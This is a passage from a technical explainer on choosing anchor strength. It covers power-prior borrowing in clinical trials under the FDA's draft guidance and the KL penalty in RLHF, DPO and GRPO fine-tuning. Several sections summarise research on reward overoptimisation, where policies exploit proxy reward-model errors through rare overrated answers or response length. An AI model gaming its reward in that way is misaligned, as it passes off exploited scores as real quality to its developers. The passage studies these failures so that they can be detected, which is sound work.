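A power prior can have the same effect. With arms of equal size and a two-sided test, p = 0.105 implies about 1,350 patients per arm. The table shows the results when an analyst adds old control patients with a 40% response rate. The last column is the chance of wrongly favouring the treatment if the true rate were 43.5% in both arms.

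| Old patients borrowed | Control estimate | Difference | p | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.5% | 3.1 points | 0.105 | 2.5% |
| 250 | 43.0% | 3.6 points | 0.047 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 42.0% | 4.6 points | 0.007 | 12% |

The lower control estimate matters more than the larger sample. If the 250 borrowed controls had also responded at 43.5%, p would have fallen only to 0.09. If the borrowed controls had done better than the new ones, borrowing could have hidden a treatment that works.

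The treatment may work, so the conclusion drawn from the smaller p-value may still be right. But the significance comes from patients who were never in the trial, and someone who sees only the final p-value can't know that.

Zhou and colleagues propose a check to run before borrowing any old data. It estimates how well the model predicts the new control patients with no borrowing and with full borrowing. If full borrowing predicts worse, the old data get no weight. Otherwise, an existing mixture method decides how much to borrow. They prove that no intermediate mixture weight scores better than both extremes, so comparing the extremes is enough. With a power prior, however, a well-chosen discount can beat both extremes, so the check could reject old data that would have been useful at partial weight.

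### Adult data in a paediatric trial

The FDA's draft guidance describes a more extreme case. When a company tests a drug in children that is already approved for adults, the adult evidence alone would usually meet the criterion for success. If the analysis included the adult data at full weight, they would often determine the conclusion regardless of the children's results.

Suppose the adult trial had 1,000 patients per arm, with response rates of 60% on the drug and 50% on placebo, and the paediatric trial has 50 children per arm. The table gives the approximate probability that the drug beats placebo, for three possible results in children:

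| Children responding, drug and placebo | a₀ = 1 | a₀ = 0.2 | a₀ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | over 0.9999 | 0.988 | 0.92 |
| 50% and 50% | over 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 0% and 50% | 0.9995 | 0.33 | 0.002 |

With full borrowing, the drug would pass a threshold of 0.975 even if no child responded to it, so the paediatric trial could not change the conclusion. With an exponent of 0.05, the drug would fail even if it worked as well in the children as in adults. An exponent of 0.2 separates these two results, but only narrowly.

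The FDA suggests centring the prior near the adult benefit but making it more uncertain, which a discount exponent would do. It also asks companies to simulate cases where the data conflict with the prior, including one where the drug has no effect in the new population.

### How a strong anchor preserves errors

In fine-tuning, a strong anchor does the most harm on prompts where the reference is rarely right. Suppose an automatic checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the success rate of the optimal policy from the reference's success rate, s:

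success rate = s · exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s · exp(1/β))

| β | Reference right 1% of the time | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 94% | 99% |

At β = 0.5, the policy does well on problems that the reference solves half the time but still fails more than nine times in ten on the hardest ones. Dymetman recommends choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A 90% target requires β = 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. A target success rate is easier to interpret than a bare β, but a single β still can't suit both kinds of prompt.

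These figures assume that training reaches the optimum. In practice it may not, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces. If the reference gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts and training samples eight answers per prompt, only about one group of eight in 1,250 contains a right answer. A strong penalty makes this worse by pulling the policy back toward the reference after each success. In DPO, premature satisfaction also preserves errors, because the training signal from a preference pair weakens before the policy ranks the pair correctly.

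### Lost exploration in arithmetic

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied exploration with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They taught it to add numbers step by step in a written scratchpad, using numbers up to a certain length, then used reinforcement learning on longer numbers. A correct sum earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The table gives the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning, when both numbers had the same length:

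| Longest numbers in pretraining | That length | One digit longer | Two digits longer | Three digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 digits | 98.9% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 9 digits | 96.4% | 78.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 11 digits | 91.2% | 75.1% | 30.7% | 0.2% |
| 13 digits | 93.0% | 88.9% | 67.7% | 20.4% |

When the model added numbers one digit longer than those in its training, most failures began at a few "critical tokens", where it left out a digit while copying a number, as though the extra digit weren't there. After such a mistake, the final sum was always wrong. The model was also less certain at these tokens. For the version trained on seven digits, certainty was 0.13 lower there than elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1.

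An ordinary KL penalty discourages changes at these tokens just as it does at others. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty at each token by the pretrained model's certainty, raised to the power 150. If the certainty is 0.999, the penalty keeps 86% of its strength. At 0.87, less than a billionth remains. (They call this exponent β, but it is not the anchor coefficient.)

They compared the two penalties on eight-digit additions, using the model trained on seven digits. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at two critical tokens often fell back to where it had started. With the weighted penalty, it rose and stayed high, and the model learned to add more accurately. They describe the improvement as significant, but in a further comparison over nine random seeds, the advantage was only slight and the error margins were wide.

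Despite the paper's title, the method keeps the penalty at full or nearly full strength wherever the pretrained model is confident. Vassoyan and colleagues did not try training without any penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the model needed one. But performance dropped drastically at an exponent of 10,000, which removes almost all of the penalty even at a certainty of 0.999, and this is indirect evidence that the model did need it.

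The weighting resembles a power prior that discounts old data more where they are less informative. But Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be confidently wrong, in which case the full penalty makes the mistake harder to correct. Exploration can also decline for reasons other than the anchor. Models pretrained on longer numbers started with higher accuracy but tended to level off during reinforcement learning, perhaps because they made fewer early mistakes to learn from.

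### Why the optimum collapses at β = 0

Without a penalty, the objective is the average reward. Moving probability from any answer to a higher-scoring one raises this average, so the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the highest score, any split of probability among them is optimal.

When the anchor is too weak, even a tiny difference in reward can make the model choose one answer almost every time. Suppose the reference gives equal probability to three answers with rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0.2. At β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the first two 52% and 48%. At β = 0.01, the split is 73% to 27%, and at β = 0.001 the first answer gets 99.995%. People would probably not notice a difference of 0.01, and a reward model can't measure it reliably.

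Korbak and colleagues expect this collapse even with a perfect reward. They cite signs of it in translation, summarisation, story writing and code generation, where models trained to maximise reward became less fluent and less varied. They add that variety is useful even when one answer is best, because a model's spread of answers can show how uncertain it is.

A checker that gives only 0 or 1 creates many ties. At β = 0, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that produces every correct answer. Dymetman shows that, in theory, a very small positive β breaks this tie usefully. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference with all its wrong answers removed. If the reference gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, the filtered model raises these to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

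A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so at the third position it can't tell what the first symbol was. The easiest way to be correct is to repeat the same symbol:

| β | Most probable sequences |
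|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The second row is missing six of the nine correct sequences, and the filtered model gives those six almost half of its probability. A small β therefore does not guarantee variety. A policy that could represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed at small β, because gradient ascent quickly concentrated its probability on a few correct sequences.

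Dymetman argues that the same limited policy could have stayed much closer to the filtered model. But the closest policy, by one of the experiment's two measures, was correct only 39% of the time. Collapse is bad if the developer wants varied solutions, but less so if one correct answer is enough.

### The overoptimisation curve

With a learned reward model, more training can make answers worse even before they lose variety. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies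 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward's gain over the starting policy followed this curve:

R = d(a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the anchor coefficient.) The researchers also studied best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its curve is R = d(a − b · d), with different values of a and b.

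The peak of the first curve is where its slope, a − b · log d − b, equals zero, so log d = a/b − 1. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the best gain remains at other distances:

| KL compared with the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One-quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | worse than the start |

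Missing the best distance from the reference by a factor of two loses little of the gain from reinforcement learning. Larger errors do more harm when the anchor is too weak. A model that moves four times too far loses 39% of the gain, while one that stops at a quarter of the best distance loses 15%. The formula is less reliable close to the reference, where it implies that the gain rises infinitely steeply.

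The best-of-n curve is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose its form from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both led to higher gold rewards, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

A distance from the reference that is safe for one method may not be safe for another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL.

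### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It mainly made training settle closer to the reference, much as stopping early would. They therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

This suggests that β determines how far the policy moves along the curve but doesn't improve the curve itself. A developer still has to choose that distance, and can do so with a penalty, or by saving checkpoints and picking the best one if they have a better judge than the proxy.

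The finding comes from one size of policy and one size of reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also trained with PPO, which limits how much the policy can change at each step, so the policy was under some restraint even in their runs with β = 0.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones.

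Win rates rose with KL and then fell. With weak anchors, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after only a quarter of the training data, and got worse as they moved further from the reference. The curve from reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these data which formula is right.

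IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately under all three methods. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which a model ranked pairs predicted the quality of its summaries well, so a developer who watches only those numbers could miss when quality peaks.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the preference data don't cover. Suppose there are three possible answers, and one annotator prefers the first to the second while another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of those two answers, and it is lowest when they are equally likely. That is true if each has a probability of 50%, but also if both have a probability near zero and the third answer has the rest. The loss therefore does not stop the model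 from producing the third answer, which no annotator judged.

A strong anchor did not prevent every kind of exploitation. Models that stayed close to the reference relied more heavily on response length, which is easy to learn from preference data. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation. A model can therefore stay close to the reference and still capture people's preferences only crudely.

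### Forgetting

A model can also improve on the preference task while losing other skills. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) measured accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K before and after training in four settings. DPO lowered accuracy by 4.6 points in one setting and raised it slightly or moderately in the others. SimPO, which has no reference model, lowered it in all four, by as much as 13.7 points. These results are consistent with an anchor protecting old skills, but DPO and SimPO also differ in other ways, such as how they treat length.

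Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that a model's KL divergence from its original version, measured on the new task, predicted how much it would forget. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task. They argue that reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already produces, which favours solutions close to the original, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards examples unlike anything it would have written.

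This gives developers a reason to monitor KL whether or not they penalise it. But KL averaged over the new task's prompts can't show which skills have suffered. InstructGPT's developers preserved skills better by mixing pretraining text into training than by strengthening the anchor. If a particular skill matters, training on examples of it protects it more directly.

### When a small divergence is not enough

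Rashidinejad and Tian prove that methods such as DPO can fail even when the policy stays close to the reference. One of their examples has three possible answers and many labels, but only one label involves a certain poor answer. If the reward gap is 1, an annotator will prefer the poor answer about 27% of the time. When that happens, no other label contradicts the preference, so DPO keeps raising the poor answer's probability on the evidence of a single label.

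In a second example, the starting policy is already the best available, and an unlucky label lowers the probability of a good answer. With rewards between 0 and 1, DPO then has at least a 10% chance of lowering average reward by more than 0.1, at every β. These small constructed problems don't show how often real training fails, but they do show that a policy's distance from the reference doesn't measure how many labels support the change.

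Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, make a broader argument about errors in the reward model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error and examine how often the error is very large. The probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

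Suppose a policy raises its average reward by about 10 by choosing answers with rewards above some threshold t. It needs to choose them with a probability of about 10/t. The table gives the KL cost if the reference's chance of exceeding t is 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e^−t (light-tailed):

| Threshold t | Probability needed | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
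| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward's errors have a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in measured reward with almost no penalty by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. It behaves like the reference nearly all the time, so its true value hardly changes, and the whole improvement comes from a few vastly overrated answers. No positive β prevents this, because the gain can be made arbitrarily large while the penalty stays arbitrarily small.

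Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. In that case, if true value has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β approaches zero. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in gold reward, so real reward models don't satisfy all these conditions. Independence is the doubtful condition, and Kwa and colleagues agree that it seems to fail in practice.

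Their tests found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B, they scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the rewards looked roughly normal. They then searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have moved the model about 13 nats from its reference and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. The result for Starling on random text was ambiguous.

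The argument is therefore more a warning about future reward models than an explanation of present failures. Training might also fail to find the extreme answers, and a reward with an upper limit rules out the problem. Kwa and colleagues are more concerned about controllers that hold KL at a target, because a policy might keep raising its reward while KL stays fixed by making rare exploits more severe.

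### Training without a KL term

Checkable rewards remove some of the reasons for a penalty. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the reward can't have a heavy tail. An accurate checker also avoids the errors of a learned reward model, which can mislead the policy. Preserving variety and old skills is still a reason to use a penalty.

DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and, in its standard form, includes a KL penalty. Dymetman notes that some work from 2025 recommends dropping the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. One example is DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system. Without the penalty, the reference model also does not have to run during training.

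In *AGPO*, researchers at Nanjing University, Peking University and the retailer JD.com tested their method on the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at three strengths. "One attempt" is the average chance of solving a problem in a single try, and "256 attempts" is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries.

| β | MATH, one attempt | AIME 2024, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2024, 256 attempts |
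|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 30.1 | 96.6 | 76.8 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 29.2 | 96.0 | 76.4 |
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 28.5 | 96.3 | 76.6 |

Removing the penalty gave slightly better results, but the anchor in the other two rows was extremely weak. AGPO gives correct answers an advantage of almost 2 over wrong ones. At β = 0.001, a fixed advantage of that size would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about e^1900 at the optimum. None of the penalties compared was strong enough to matter much at the optimum, although even a weak one can slow training.

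The researchers credit their method's emphasis on discouraging wrong answers. Their comparison with other methods supports this, because two versions of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, both had no KL penalty but gave different results on MATH:

| Method | β | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 63.1 | 96.7 |
| PPO | 0.001 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
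| GRPO | 0.005 | 76.2 | 94.7 |
| REINFORCE | 0 | 74.1 | 92.3 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 0 | 76.3 | 96.6 |
| AGPO | 0 | 77.2 | 96.6 |

Standard REINFORCE weights correct and wrong answers equally. It improved the success rate on a single attempt but lowered it by 4.4 points over 256 attempts, so the model could no longer solve some problems it had previously solved occasionally. The weighted version, which reduces the weight on correct answers to one-tenth, lost almost nothing over 256 attempts. PPO and GRPO narrowed the model's range of answers despite their small penalties for moving away from the reference. In these experiments, how a method weighted correct answers affected variety more than whether it had a weak anchor.

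The main counterargument comes from *AGPO* itself, which reports that performance with β = 0 declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps and describes a minimal penalty as a safeguard for stability. Its researchers still prefer β = 0 in practice, which works if they stop training before the decline. In that case, limiting the number of steps partly replaces the anchor, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison of the penalty to early stopping.

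These results are weak evidence about training on people's preferences, where the reward model can be wrong and more optimisation can exploit its errors. A developer who drops the penalty there would need frequent checks by a better judge and a rule for when to stop training.

### Signs of a poorly chosen strength

A low reward can mean that the anchor is too strong or that the policy never finds good answers, and a high reward can come from real progress or from exploiting flaws in the reward function. The measurements below help tell these cases apart.

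| Problem | Sign | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Old patients supply the significance | The result is positive only with borrowing | The estimate and p-value at a₀ = 0, next to the borrowed result |
| Old data overwhelm the new trial | Every plausible new result leads to the same conclusion | The analysis repeated with simulated results that show no effect or harm |
| The model keeps the reference's errors | Gains occur mainly on prompts the reference already handled well | Success rate grouped by the reference's own success rate |
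| Lost exploration | Reward levels off while KL stays low | The probability of the right choice at points where the reference was uncertain |
| Collapse | Repeated samples are nearly identical | Entropy, and the share of problems solved in many attempts |
| Overoptimisation | Proxy reward rises while answers get worse | A better judge's scores at several checkpoints, plotted against √KL |
| Drift to unseen answers in DPO | Loss improves but win rate falls | Win rates of fresh samples, starting in the first quarter of training |
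| Heavy-tailed reward errors | Average reward jumps with little change in KL | The distribution of rewards, and human review of the highest-scoring answers |
| Forgetting | Preference scores rise while other skills decline | Tests of skills outside the preference data, compared with the starting model |

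## Testing the chosen strength before relying on it

Most of these failures can be found in advance. The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance describes how a drug company should look for them before a trial begins. Language model developers have no comparable checklist for β, but they can calibrate it on a small set of gold labels or try other values without retraining.

### What the FDA asks of a trial that borrows

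The FDA lists the guidance as a draft with nonbinding recommendations, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the guidance's central message as a demand for justification, not just permission to use Bayesian methods.

The company first has to justify its choice of earlier data. The FDA wants it to set criteria beforehand, search for all the relevant evidence, including evidence that casts doubt on the drug, and give a reason for each source it leaves out. Relevance depends on whether the old and new trials have similar patients, treatments and outcome measures, and on whether standard care has changed since the old trial. Borrowing a randomised comparison usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing a control group alone.

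The company then fixes the prior and a criterion for success in the trial protocol. The criterion is usually Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results that will be borrowed. Otherwise an analyst could pick the exponent that gives the most favourable prior.

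The guidance classifies a power prior with a fixed exponent as static discounting. It is simple to use, but it may perform worse than an adaptive method when the old and new data conflict. Adaptive methods have more settings for the company to justify.

### Simulating conflict

Before the trial, the company simulates it many times over a range of true effects, including no effect in the new population. The earlier example of an adult trial with 1,000 patients per arm and a paediatric trial with 50 shows what this can reveal. Suppose success requires a 97.5% probability that the drug beats placebo. A normal approximation gives these chances of declaring success:

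| True benefit in children | No borrowing | a₀ = 0.05 | a₀ = 0.1 | a₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, as in adults | 17% | 23% | 36% | 75% |
| 5 points | 7% | 10% | 19% | 56% |
| None | 2.5% | 4% | 8% | 37% |
| 5 points of harm | 0.7% | 1% | 3% | 20% |

None of these designs is good. Fifty children per arm are too few to detect a 10-point benefit without borrowing, and with the exponent that raises the chance of success to 75%, a useless drug would also pass 37% of the time.

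The 37% matters more if the drug is likely to be useless. The FDA therefore suggests calculating the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. This requires a "design prior", which generates the true effects in the simulation and can differ from the "analysis prior" applied to the results. Suppose the drug has an 80% chance of working as well in children as in adults and a 20% chance of doing nothing. With a₀ = 0.2, a positive conclusion would be right 89% of the time. If the chances were even, it would be right only 67% of the time. With a₀ = 0.05, the figures would be 96% and 85%. The FDA recommends trying several design priors, some of them pessimistic.

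### Measuring the prior's influence

The guidance recommends reporting the prior's effective sample size and comparing it with the size of the new trial. Here, an exponent of 0.2 makes the adult data worth 200 patients per arm. With 50 children per arm, the prior would supply four-fifths of the information. If the borrowing is adaptive, the company should recalculate the effective sample size after the trial.

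The FDA advises against measuring influence by the rise in false positives. It argues that assuming no effect contradicts a prior that expects one, and that adaptive methods borrow less when the observed effect is small. The second argument does not apply to a fixed exponent. The company still has to simulate the case of no effect, so reviewers would see the 37%.

Finally, the company plans sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors. Its final report should show the results at several strengths of borrowing and assess whether the data conflicted with the prior. For a complex design, the FDA also wants the company to compare it with simpler designs, which would show whether borrowing achieved anything that a larger trial could not.

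### Bounding false positives directly

Simulations cover only the scenarios someone thought to include. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* proposes BOND, a method that limits false positives for every difference between the trials up to a chosen size.

The analyst sets a radius, ρ, equal to the largest plausible Wasserstein distance between the old and new populations. This distance is the smallest average change in patients' characteristics and outcomes that would turn one population into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, a radius of 0.05 implies that the response rates differ by at most five percentage points.

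If the analyst borrows only control patients, BOND works as follows:

1. Let w be the old patients' share of the control estimate. A drift of ρ can bias the estimated treatment effect by at most w·ρ.
2. Subtract w·ρ from the estimated effect before testing whether it is above zero.
3. Choose the w that maximises (target effect − 2wρ) / standard error. The bias counts twice because the test subtracts it once, and the true drift might also have lowered the estimate by as much.

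The paper proves that in large samples this correction keeps false positives at the nominal rate for any drift within the radius, and that no smaller fixed correction would. The guarantee fails if the true drift exceeds the radius, but an unlimited radius would rule out borrowing.

In the earlier example, where response rates were 46.6% with treatment and 43.5% without, borrowing 1,000 old controls with a 40% response rate lowered p from 0.105 to 0.007. The old patients account for 43% of the combined control estimate, so a radius of 3.5 points, the actual gap between the control groups, gives a correction of 1.5 points. This reduces the estimated effect from 4.6 points to 3.1, the same as without borrowing, and raises p to about 0.07. That is still below 0.105 only because borrowing reduces the standard error.

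BOND would borrow no controls in this case if the target effect were five points. With arms of equal size and similar variance, step 3 implies that borrowing controls helps only if the radius is below a quarter of the target effect, which is 1.25 points here. Few analysts could rule out a drift of that size.

The paper compares BOND with other methods in simulations with 200 new patients and 500 old ones. The table gives each method's worst result across a range of differences between the trials. The last column covers simulations where only old controls were available and their outcomes had drifted.

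| Method | Power, matching trials | False positives, different patients | Power, drifted controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 40% | 2.7% | 40% |
| Full pooling | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Power prior, a₀ = 0.5 | 77% | 98% | 0% |
| Robust MAP prior | 74% | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| BOND | 77% | 2.7% | 40% |

BOND did well in all three settings. But its radius in these runs was 1.5 times a distance estimated from the data, and the proof covers only a radius fixed beforehand.

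The paper's example from real trials is less convincing. In two colorectal cancer trials, 12.8% of the new control patients responded to treatment, compared with 36.7% of the earlier ones. With a radius of zero, BOND borrowed the equivalent of 294 earlier patients, cutting the new drug's estimated benefit from 15.6 to 6.5 percentage points. The paper calls this a good balance between efficiency and validity, but a radius of zero assumes that the two groups are identical, which they plainly were not. At a radius of 0.05 BOND borrowed 12 patients, and at 0.10 or more it borrowed none. BOND's main advantage is that clinicians can debate a plausible difference in response rates more easily than they can debate an exponent.

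### Calibrating on gold labels

A developer can measure something that a trial statistician has to assume, because it is possible to generate answers and have a better judge score them. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the tempered-and-tilted formula, use gold labels to choose its two exponents, α on the reference and 1/β on the reward:

1. Sample up to n answers from the reference for each calibration prompt.
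2. Record each answer's gold score, proxy reward and log probability under the reference.
3. Start with both exponents at 1. Weight each answer in proportion to exp((α − 1) · log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β). The 1 subtracted from α reflects that the answers already came from the reference.
4. Calculate the average gold score under these weights, and adjust the exponents by gradient ascent to raise it.

Suppose the first answer has a log probability of −5 and a reward of 2, and the second has a log probability of −3 and a reward of 0.5. With both exponents at 1, the second answer gets 62% of the weight. Lowering α to 0.5 gives the first answer 62%, because the reference counts for less. The gold scores determine which setting is better.

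In the earlier example of science questions with a simulated reward model, the researchers calibrated on 200 questions and held out 4,041. The reference scored 63.4% when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. Following the reward alone worked well when the reward was accurate and badly otherwise, while the calibrated combination generally matched or beat both sources. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight because its choice of an answer was then evidence against that answer. If the researchers did not allow negative weights, calibration gave the reward no weight and accuracy fell back to the reference's level.

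The second test used GSM8K, with 200 problems for calibration and 1,119 held out, and no reward model. One language model generated the answers, and calibration chose how much weight to give the log probabilities of four models, including the generator. The table gives accuracy averaged over 20 to 200 answers per problem. "Best simple rule" selects the answer that scores highest under one model or under the unweighted sum, whichever worked best.

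| Generator | One sampled answer | Best simple rule | Calibrated, highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Most of the gain came from choosing among many answers, and calibration added 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker generators. Calibration helped most when a weak model generated the answers and a stronger one could judge them. With Gemma-3 or Qwen2 as the generator, Phi-3.5 got a weight of about 34 or 35, and no other model got more than about 10. When Phi-3.5 was the generator, the other models added little.

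A developer with a separate reward model could fix α at 1 and use the same procedure to estimate β before any fine-tuning. But 200 answers would be too few to imitate a policy far from the reference, because reweighting them cannot produce a divergence above log 200, or 5.3 nats. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on small models and on tasks with checkable answers, so its value for open-ended preferences is unknown.

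### Imitating other strengths without retraining

Once a developer has trained one model, its outputs can approximate those of models trained at other strengths. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the formula for the optimal policy, in which the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference's is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising that ratio to a power λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ:

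π_(β/λ)(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π_β(y)^λ

In the running example, the reference gives answer A a probability of 0.2, and the optimum at β = 1 gives it 0.5. The odds of A are therefore 1 to 4 under the reference and 1 to 1 at the optimum, a ratio of 4. Setting λ = 2 squares this ratio, so the new odds are 1/4 × 4² = 4. That is a probability of 0.8, the same as at the optimum for β = 0.5.

Nobody can apply the formula to every possible text, so the method mixes the models one token at a time. For each token, it multiplies the trained model's next-token scores by λ and the reference's by 1 − λ, adds the products, and converts the sums to probabilities.

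Mixing the two models token by token is exact for one-token answers but can be inaccurate for longer ones. Suppose the reference gives three answers probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the trained model gives them 47.5%, 2.5% and 50%. Only the first two answers begin with the same token, so both models give that token a probability of 50%. At half the β, the first answer should rise to 64%, but token-by-token mixing keeps the shared first token at 50%, so the first answer cannot rise above that.

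Liu and colleagues compared the approximation with retraining on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a T5-Large model at β = 0.1, used the approximation to imitate strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and also trained a model at each strength. A larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitated and retrained models had similar win rates, and both showed that the original anchor was too strong. On a second measure, how often a model ranked the human-preferred summary first, the gap between them widened as λ rose above 1. Very large values of λ made some chat answers incoherent.

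The method can show that a stronger anchor would reduce performance only slightly. For Zephyr 7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, scores on a chat benchmark stayed near their peak at λ = 0.5. Liu and colleagues therefore retrained it at β = 0.2. The new model did about as well on the chat benchmark and kept more of the original's skill at maths.

In a later test, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, applied λ = 2 to four DPO models. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and raw ones on Arena-Hard:

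| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, λ = 2 | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |

The larger models improved substantially, which suggests that their anchors were too strong or that training stopped too early. Most results for the smaller models were worse. Zhu and colleagues report the same AlpacaEval scores for both small models at λ = 2, so one of those entries may be a mistake. They did not retrain at half the β, so the comparison does not show how accurately λ = 2 imitates that retraining.

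Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues recommend using the method to find promising strengths, then retraining only at those. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the idea to image generators, where retraining also takes a lot of computation.

### A test plan for one fine-tuning run

The following plan is an original proposal that combines these methods, and no published study has tested it as a whole. It assumes a developer is training a model of about 8 billion parameters on 60,000 preference pairs with the standard DPO loss.

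1. **Set aside the test data.** Before training, hold out 1,600 prompts with their preference pairs. Use half to choose β and keep the other half for a final test. In each half, 400 pairs should have a negative reference margin after correcting for length, and 400 a positive one.
2. **Screen the strengths.** Train once at β = 0.01. Use λ = 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 to imitate strengths of about 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Starting with a weak anchor keeps λ below 1, where the approximation is more reliable. Have a judge model that played no part in labelling the training data compare the results. If training at 0.01 produces degenerate text, start at 0.03 instead.
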